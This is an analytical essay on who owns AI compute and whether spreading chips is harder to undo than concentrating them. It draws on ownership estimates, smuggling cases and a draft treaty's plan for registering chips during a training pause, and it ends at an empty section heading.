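# Is spreading AI compute harder to undo than concentrating it?

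## AI compute, who holds it, and what a pause would require of it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Developers have made their models more capable largely by using more of it, and governments now treat the chips as a strategic good by subsidising production, restricting exports and building public stocks. People disagree about who should hold them. Some who want governments to be able to pause or oversee AI favour keeping compute with a few holders for now. They argue that chips are hard to collect once they have spread across the world, whereas a few holders can share theirs later. Critics reply that those holders may use their chips to avoid ever having to share them.

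### Chips, data centres and models

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple arithmetic operations at once. These operations make up most of the work in a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used in 2023 and 2024, which can perform just under 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second. Newer chips do more, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The conversion is based on each chip's specifications on paper, but actual performance also depends on memory, software and the task.

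Companies wire these chips together by the tens of thousands and house them in data centres, industrial sites with their own cooling and a large power supply. The largest that Epoch AI has identified is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts, enough to power a mid-sized city.

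The same chips can train AI models and run them. In training, a model processes a large body of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model is called inference. One copy needs far less compute than training does, perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But popular models serve enormous numbers of people, so total inference use is large. Amazon's cloud business once said inference made up 90% of its workload. The share is smaller at a company that builds leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training.

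### Why governments regard chips as a point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they give four reasons.

Large concentrations of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre catalogue explains that analysts look for rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. They can be counted and their speeds are published, whereas no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

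The remaining reason is that few firms can make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia also held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Nvidia is less dominant today among AI chips of all kinds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google's own TPU chips had reached a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Huawei had also overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance. Huawei's growth matters more for control, because a country that makes its own chips is harder to cut off.

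Governments have already used these properties. In October 2022 the United States barred Chinese organisations from buying the chips most relevant to AI, and it tightened the rules a year later.

### Four things that can spread

"Spreading compute" can refer to four things: who owns the chips, where they are located, who can rent time on them, and who has a copy of a model's weights. A policy that spreads one of these may leave the others as concentrated as before. If a government pays for university researchers to rent time from Amazon, for example, more people can use the chips, but Amazon still owns them. Sastry and colleagues point out that such subsidies can strengthen the largest cloud companies.

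Companies can use far more compute than they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the three largest users of compute at the end of 2025, but they own very little of it.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
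| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the parent companies knows how much of their compute goes to the AI labs. Google rents much of its compute to customers, and Meta uses much of its own to choose what appears in people's feeds.

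Rental arrangements can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips stayed in Memphis and SpaceXAI still owned them, but a direct competitor was now using them.

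For reversibility, distributing compute means putting chips under the control of many independent owners. Renting out access is a much weaker way to distribute it, because the owner can end that access.

Unlike chips, model weights are information, so anyone who has the file can easily copy it, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. After a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, no one can say how many copies exist, let alone retrieve them. Attempts to call back published information have a poor record. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is in one place at a time, and while one person uses its full capacity, nobody else can. If a government sells 10,000 chips to 100 buyers, there are still only 10,000 chips to recover, though recovering them may be slow,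 expensive or politically impossible.

Releasing weights is therefore close to permanent, while the dispersal of chips can be more or less permanent. Weights are useless without chips to run them on, but someone who has both can run the model without anyone's permission. They can also retrain it cheaply, which Sastry and colleagues note can make a model less safe. Spreading chips across many hands therefore increases what people can do with released weights, even though the chips themselves can still be counted.

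### Who owns the chips now

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google alone had around 5 million, or a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The hyperscalers' growing share also gives them more influence with customers and governments.

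The five leading developers in the table probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the time. Together they used about 6 million H100-equivalents. About 20 million had been sold by that date, but installation takes time, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. The rest of the running capacity went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, recommender systems, scientific work and other uses. A pause aimed at the leading developers would therefore leave a great deal of capacity in other uses, and someone could in principle switch it to training.

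These figures are estimates built from company accounts, analysts' reports and reported purchases, and they leave several things out. The most important gap for the question of spread is the category Epoch AI calls "Other", because the data are thinnest for the owners among whom compute has already spread. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures attributes about a quarter of all Nvidia compute to owners other than the hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company with roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents. These owners include national projects in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore, and dozens of smaller firms that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them.

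Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty in these figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The top of that range would more than double the Chinese holding but would come to only about 8% of the world total, too little to threaten the hyperscalers' lead.

Other problems with the data are smaller or could make the total either too low or too high. The world total excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It includes old chips that owners may have retired. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the total in April 2026 because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The ownership figures don't give the chips' locations. A separate catalogue of large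 sites does, but Epoch AI estimates that it covered only 46% of deployed AI compute in early December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

As of the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had not published the hyperscalers' share of AI compute for any quarter after 2025, and newer evidence is mixed on whether that share is rising or falling. Nvidia told investors that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from other customers, and that the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over half. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google may not own all of these chips, because Epoch AI had reported that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 rather than rent them.

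The age of the 71% figure matters because the stock of AI compute grows so fast. It roughly tripled during 2025, when about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were added. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held, 2026 will have added more than 30 million, and most of today's AI compute would then be newer than the latest ownership estimate.

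### What a pause would need

A pause is an enforced halt or slowdown in training more capable AI models, within one country or across many. Calls for this or similar measures became prominent in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that government should have the power to block risky training and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

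Any pause that works through compute begins with a limit on training. Regulators would most likely express the limit in FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used that unit when it required companies to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the chips work at a third of their rated speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two and a half weeks, while a cluster of 1,000 takes almost five years. A limit at that level would therefore constrain large holders but barely affect small ones, unless the small ones could pool their chips. Regulators would also need to revise it regularly, since better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. And it would miss much of the work that leads to new models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments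 rather than final training runs.

A limit on compute is hard to enforce unless authorities know where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to report to authorities and creating an international register of AI chips. Tracking chips is easier when a few companies own most of them. At the end of 2025, a government could have accounted for about 70% of the world's AI compute by questioning five companies, all within US jurisdiction. To account for the rest, it would have had to deal with dozens of cloud firms, foreign national projects, Chinese companies and smugglers. Satellites cannot find every site.

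A register of existing chips has to come with control of new ones. If sales keep growing at their present rate, a register that is complete today would be missing more than half of the world's compute within a year unless new production is added. The obvious place to record chips is where they leave the factory, which is feasible for the most advanced ones because few manufacturers make them. It works less well for chips that China designs and makes for itself, unless China takes part.

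The hardest requirement is checking what people do with the chips. A pause on training would presumably let existing models keep running, and from the outside, a data center answering customers' questions looks much like one training a new model. Sastry and colleagues describe several options. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs, or monitor workloads in ways that protect privacy. Manufacturers could limit the speed of connections between chips so that owners can't combine enough of them for a large training run. Starting such a run could also require approval from several parties. Many of these ideas are untested, some still need basic research, and Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

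A pause would be easier to enforce in some ways when developers rent their chips. When OpenAI trains a model on Oracle's chips, Oracle has records of the job and can cut it off. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train on their own chips, so there is no outside provider to report them, and a government would have to send its own inspectors or rely on checks inside the hardware.

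## The argument that spreading compute is harder to undo than concentrating it

A pause is easier to enforce while a few companies own most of the chips, as they do now. That alone is a weak reason to keep things that way. Governments often adopt policies they later regret, and a mistaken policy does limited harm if they can undo it. The case for keeping compute concentrated therefore depends on showing that concentration is easier to undo than spreading.

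### What counts as reversible

Reversibility is a matter of degree. How reversible a step is depends on the answers to five questions about undoing it:

- Who can undo it? A company can sell its own chips, but a government that wants chips back from owners abroad needs other governments to help.
- What does undoing it cost, in money, force and political support?
- How fast can it happen?
- How complete is the result? Inspectors may recover 95% of the chips and never find the rest.
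- What is the deadline, after which undoing the step no longer helps?

A step is reversible in time for a particular actor if, after deciding to act, that actor can restore enough of the earlier position before the deadline, with sacrifices it is willing to make. If doing so would take until after the deadline, the step is reversible only in principle.

Suppose a government sells 1 million H100-equivalents in equal lots to 2,000 buyers and keeps a perfect register of them. Years later it decides on a pause, because its advisers expect someone to train a dangerous model within six months. Its inspectors have the legal power to put every owner's chips under monitoring, but they can visit only 40 owners a week, so they will need 50 weeks. After six months, 960 owners will still have 480,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents. If those owners could pool their chips and run them at a third of their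 rated speed, they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under four days. If the deadline were 18 months away instead, the government could reverse the sale in time.

Concentration can also become impossible to undo after a certain time. Suppose the government had left the million chips with three companies and later ordered them to sell half, and the companies fought the order in court for four years before losing. The delay does little harm if the companies are no stronger by then. But if they need only three years to become powerful enough to block any such order, the government has acted too late, even though its order was lawful.

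Partly undoing concentration also achieves more than partly undoing spread. Sharing out a fifth of the chips that a few companies hold gives other people something to work with straight away, whereas recovering a fifth of the chips that have spread leaves a pause about as unenforceable as before. This favours concentration, but less than it first appears to, because people with a fifth of the compute may be unable to restrain a rival with the rest.

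### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments may later need a pause in training more capable AI models.
2. A pause works only if authorities control nearly all the chips that could contribute to such training.
3. Once chips have spread to many independent owners, nobody can gather them back in time.
4. Governments, or the holders themselves, can open up concentrated chips whenever they want.
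5. Waiting to spread chips costs less than losing the ability to pause.

Therefore, compute should stay concentrated for now.

The asymmetry depends on premises 3 and 4. Under them, T is longer than D for gathering spread chips back and shorter than D for opening up concentrated ones. If premise 3 is false, a government can spread chips today and collect them when it needs to, and the argument loses its main support. If premise 4 is false, concentration may also be permanent. The choice would then be between two irreversible steps, and it would depend on which loss is worse and which is more likely. If both premises are false, concentrating chips is harder to undo than spreading them, and caution about irreversible steps becomes a reason to spread them.

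Premise 1 is easy to accept because it requires only a real chance that a pause will someday be justified, even if none is justified today. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the ability to halt AI development on demand an "Off Switch", and argue that building one should be uncontroversial even among people who see no present need to use it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. Someone certain that no pause will ever be needed can ignore the rest of the argument and decide who should hold chips on other grounds, such as price or national security.

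The argument depends heavily on the word "nearly" in premise 2. If a pause requires control of only the largest sites, owners of small lots can keep their chips, and governments can hand out a good deal of compute without weakening the pause. How small a lot has to be depends on whether owners can pool chips over the internet and on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Both can change after the chips have been sold.

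Premise 5 could fail even if the other four hold. Keeping an option open is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh the harms, and delay harms countries without their own compute. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, relays a Financial Times report that the British government is assessing the damage it would suffer if it lost access to leading American models. One reason for the review was a temporary US restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Britain says it is reducing its dependence with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. For such a country, "for now" could mean years of relying on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco.

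### Barnett's account of how governments lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this argument. Barnett starts with a plan for restraint and then asks what could make it unworkable. Under the plan, states ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. New chips go only to those sites. States also restrict research that would weaken the limit and verify one another's compliance. People can keep using existing models.

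The plan focuses on training because running a finished model takes so few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, authorities would have to watch even small clusters, so Barnett wants governments to be able to stop such a model before anyone trains it.

He identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose that ability, in four groups, and gives each one of three grades of reversibility.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
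|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of compute at inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can act and spread autonomously | | |
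| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI company influence; states refusing verification; lack of deterrence |

The grades are judgments, and Barnett attaches no costs or times to them, so a "difficult" reversal could take six months or twenty years. But they do show where a well-informed advocate of restraint expects the permanent losses, and none of the "almost impossible" entries is about hardware.

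His table grades losing track of existing hardware as "difficult", but in the text he writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The difference may be partly due to which chips he has in mind. He thinks a state with enough political will could still give up chips it had placed in hidden facilities. Chips scattered among thousands of owners, some of them smuggled and without sales records, would be harder to gather. But premise 3 requires only that gathering take longer than the deadline allows, and "difficult" may be enough if the deadline is close.

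Losing track of chips is difficult to reverse, and it may lead to something even harder to reverse. The table of how pathways feed into each other includes the possibility that untracked chips directly cause the development of a dangerous model. Barnett considers this development almost impossible to undo, because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights. So even if a government eventually recovered every chip, it might be unable to reverse what someone had done with them. This is a better defence of premise 3 than the claim that the chips are lost for good.

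Two of the other pathways affect how much of the world's compute a pause must cover. Distributed training would let people combine small clusters that the rules permit. Algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years at the low end and fewer than 30 at the high end. Premise 2 therefore becomes more demanding over time, and chips that were harmless when a government sold them may become dangerous later. The same trend limits what concentration can achieve. If 30 chips were enough, controlling the hyperscalers would no longer secure a pause, and Barnett accepts that unchecked algorithmic progress would probably make compute governance infeasible eventually.

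Premise 4 gets much less attention. The closest the paper comes to it is grading AI company influence "reversible", and Barnett offers little support for that grade. His discussion of that influence suggests the opposite. He expects AI companies to gain economic and political power, lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own systems to sway the public. His table also lists company influence as worsening society's dependence on AI, which he grades "difficult" to reverse. If so, a government might curb the companies' influence and still face a public that resists any restriction. But Barnett is asking whether governments can restrain AI, and a company that can't prevent a pause might still be able to keep its chips.

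In earlier work with Scher, Barnett was more concerned about concentration. They compared four possible futures and rated each for the risk that the world would lock in harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rated the risk high for a project in which the US government races to establish unilateral control over AI, and medium for the other three, including the halt they preferred. Supporters of a pause can therefore believe that concentration in some hands is very hard to reverse.

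Barnett advises governments to act early because nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, and there may be no warning before the limit. He recommends that they restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access instead, require new chips to report their location, and keep the equipment for making chips in few places. He thinks newly produced chips are considerably easier to track than those already distributed. He describes the cost today as relatively small but doesn't estimate it.

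This plan needs chips to be in a few known sites whose operators accept monitoring, but it doesn't strictly need them to have few owners. A monitored data centre could hold chips belonging to fifty universities. A single state could defeat the pause by keeping a large stock of chips in a secret military site, even if compute remained as concentrated as before. Barnett himself warns that governments might stockpile chips in anticipation of a ban. The argument for keeping compute with the present hyperscalers assumes that they will submit to inspection when it is needed.

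### The claim that concentration is the harder step to undo

Critics of concentration mostly agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. They disagree about which danger will last. Few of them write specifically about who owns chips, and none of those discussed here sets out the case in numbered steps, but applied to compute it has a parallel form:

- People outside the leading companies and governments may later need to restrain whoever controls the most capable AI.
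- They can do that only if they have compute that the controllers cannot switch off.
- Once the holders are far enough ahead, nobody can make them open up their chips.
- Society can manage the dangers of spread chips by other means, including better defences and owners who keep one another in check.

Therefore, spreading should begin before the holders' lead becomes permanent.

The third of these steps contradicts premise 4, and critics have given different reasons for that step. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, attributed the danger to regulation. It warned that under the licensing ideas being discussed at the time, only a few companies would have access to the most advanced AI, and their "dominance will be enshrined". If the leading companies' protection comes from the law, a later government can repeal that law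 unless the companies have become too influential by then.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, puts more weight on cost. He points out that a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars to train, and that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can no longer work at that level. The result is what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the consent of a few companies to take part, and repealing a regulation would not change that.

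Konwinski's main historical example is the internet. He argues that it stayed open because particular people chose open protocols at critical moments, when telecom and computing incumbents had strong reasons to want a closed system. The example supports the idea that the chance to open something up can pass. It is less useful for judging whether compute can be shared out, because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy and a data centre costs billions. Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, but concedes that it would not match the largest labs' budgets. The commons would also be a single large, visible site of the kind Barnett's inspectors could monitor.

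Some safety researchers who fear what would happen if AI spread freely also worry that holders of compute might make their position permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists both the concentration of power and the irreversible lock-in of values among the risks of AI.

The critics' case reached a wide audience in July 2026 through an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed. The letter warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". It was about who can obtain model weights. Amazon signed it, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* also names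 Microsoft, Meta and Google as signatories. Four of the five hyperscalers therefore signed a warning about concentrated AI while they owned most of the chips needed to run it.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He was stricter on chips, and wanted the United States to stop selling powerful ones to China and to crack down on smuggling. This would keep compute concentrated in certain countries, however it was distributed within them.

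### The dispute between Baker and Amodei

Three weeks later, the disagreement became a public argument about concentration. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the podcast All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. In the exchange that followed on X, Baker wrote that if AI may be dangerous, society can either "concentrate it in the hands of a chosen few companies and politicians" through regulation or "distribute it widely".

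The technology writer 瓦砾村夫 (2026) published Baker's reply at length in Chinese in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*. Baker grants that both sides have reasonable arguments and that the question is whether AI is too dangerous to concentrate or too dangerous to disperse. He chooses dispersal. He wants as many AI systems as possible to exist, so that one is more likely to share his values, and he relies on a balance among them to stop any one from taking over. He also endorses Mark Zuckerberg's view that trusting absolute power to be benevolent has historically gone badly.

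Amodei answered on 15 August that this was "a false choice". He argued that fair institutions can spread power too, and compared them to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", more because of scaling laws than regulation. Scaling laws are the regular improvements in a model's performance that come from training it with more resources. He wrote that open-weight models help somewhat, but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips".

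That reply exposes a gap in Baker's position. A thousand different models do not balance one another if they all run in five companies' data centres, because any of those companies can cut off its tenants. Baker's balance also needs independent compute, and he did not explain where that would come from. But Amodei's account of who has the compute is imprecise. He identified those with the most chips as roughly "the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". That fairly describes who uses the chips, but the owners can withdraw them, and the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use are mostly owned by other companies.

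Amodei also denied that slowing the leaders would entrench them. Under Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, governments would regulate the speed of the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Such a policy would reduce concentration for a while, but followers who reached the frontier would also have to slow down, and enforcing that would again require control of their chips.

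Critics doubted that the leading companies should have this role at all. David Sacks, a venture investor and adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post that Kahn quotes that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". This misdescribes Amodei, who had just asked for limits on the leading companies and room for open models. Eran Shir, founder of the technology company Nexar, made a better objection in a comment that 瓦砾村夫 also translated. He asked why the people who are best at training models should be the best at deciding how society uses them, and said he would take Amodei's case more seriously if Anthropic handed control of its models to a public committee.

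Every side had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free open-weight models undercut. Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock-market listings. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, whose AI business competes with Anthropic and also rents it chips. Nvidia, which signed the open-weights letter, gains when more buyers want their own chips, and the cloud companies that signed it can rent out chips to run open models. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but claims that a company's preferred policy is cheap or easy to reverse deserve more scrutiny when that company would profit from it.

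If Amodei's structural claim is right, it counts against premise 4. A government that spread compute would be working against the economics that had concentrated it, and might have to intervene repeatedly to stop the chips, or their use, from gradually returning to the largest companies.

Premise 3 could still hold even if the same economics pulled scattered compute back together without any help from inspectors, because the other owners' share can fall while the amount they hold grows. At the end of 2025, owners other than the hyperscalers held 29% of about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8 million. If the world total tripled while their share fell to 20%, they would hold 12 million. Ownership would be more concentrated, but a government trying to enforce a pause would have about twice as much compute to account for outside the five largest companies.

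## Finding and gathering chips after they have spread

Premise 3 is that nobody can gather chips back in time once they have spread to many independent owners. To gather them, an authority has to find out who bought the chips, require owners to declare them, search for those nobody declared, and inspect the sites. Then it has to monitor the chips, move them or switch them off. Some of these steps could take days and others years, depending mainly on how small the clusters are and whether the local government helps.

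### A draft treaty's plan for existing chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for gathering chips. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

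Article V of the draft covers any group of chips, in one place or networked together, with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Each country has 120 days to locate all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Owners then need approval to move chips, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

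Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with added cameras and inspectors. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move to larger monitored sites, but their owners would still own the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

The threshold of 16 follows from the limit on training. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster of 10,000 reaches 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days, while 16 chips need about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which shortens the times to 1.2 days and two years.

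The number of sites to find depends on how owners have divided the chips. The table shows how many sites there would be if a million H100-equivalents were split into equal clusters of different sizes. It also gives the deadlines proposed in Appendix D of the draft for authorities to register clusters above each size.

| H100-equivalents per cluster | Clusters to find | Time for one cluster to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft's target for registration |
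|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 weeks | Day 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 62,500 | 5 years | Year 2 |

To reach every cluster before it could finish a prohibited run, inspectors would need to visit about 35 a day in each of these cases. Splitting the chips into smaller clusters doesn't raise this rate, because the number of clusters and the time each needs to finish a run grow in the same proportion. But the visits go on for years, and each cluster is harder to find. The calculation also assumes that each cluster trains alone. If owners can train one model across many sites, inspectors no longer have the extra time.

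The draft's targets closely match how long clusters of each size would take to break the limit under the draft's faster assumptions: 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000 and 117 days for 100. They are requirements for how fast chips must be gathered, rather than estimates of how fast they would be. The deadlines for the smallest clusters are also inconsistent. Article V of the treaty text gives countries 120 days for everything above 16 H100-equivalents, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100.

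### What sales records can establish

Authorities would start with the companies that sell chips and build servers, because their records cover almost every chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, used public estimates to gauge how many chips authorities could trace this way. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million had gone to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for.

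These units are H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI uses the same unit in its estimate of about 20 million worldwide. Inspectors would have to count physical devices, which differ in number.

"Traced" is also too strong a word for these data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its analysts divide total sales among owners and don't follow individual chips. The figure of a million missing chips is a rough judgement based on these estimates. A government could do better, since it can demand invoices and serial numbers that Epoch AI never sees.

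Even complete invoices show only where a chip went first. In late November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte had to explain how one of its servers, containing banned Nvidia chips, had turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

A larger case shows how long a dispute over missing chips can last. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found only about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it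 had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (CNA, 2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

This case involved a single buyer, and the seller had the records and a commercial reason to settle the matter. Outsiders still could not confirm the count about a year after the audit, whereas Article V would give every country 120 days.

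### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the best evidence of how many chips become untraceable when some owners want to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a wide range for smuggling into China, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. The first starts with chips diverted from legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe about 157,000 of these, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. It drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose that rate. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate starts with resale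 inside China and multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

The two results overlap, but this only modestly supports either one, because both use some of the same chips and news reports. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier made a similar estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from them, so this agreement isn't independent evidence either.

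Supermicro, an American server maker some of whose employees face charges, accounts for about half of the compute on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and Megaspeed's missing chips account for nearly 40%. If Nvidia really has found Megaspeed's chips, much of the known evidence of diversion disappears. Epoch AI's model allows for this possibility. Grunewald cites a newer report alleging that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more than all the diverted chips on Epoch AI's list, though some chips may be counted in both.

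Comparing two countries' customs records is another way to detect smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the analysis appeared in September 2026, after most of the goods had presumably been in use for a year or more.

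Smuggled chips may still be recoverable. They are missing from American records, but Chinese law doesn't forbid their sale, and vendors advertise them openly enough that journalists have interviewed dozens of sellers. If China joined an agreement and wanted it to work, its police could question those vendors and their customers. Without China's help, the United States can do little about chips already there. Smuggling therefore supports premise 3 most strongly when the country holding the chips doesn't want to give them up.

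### Declarations and compensation

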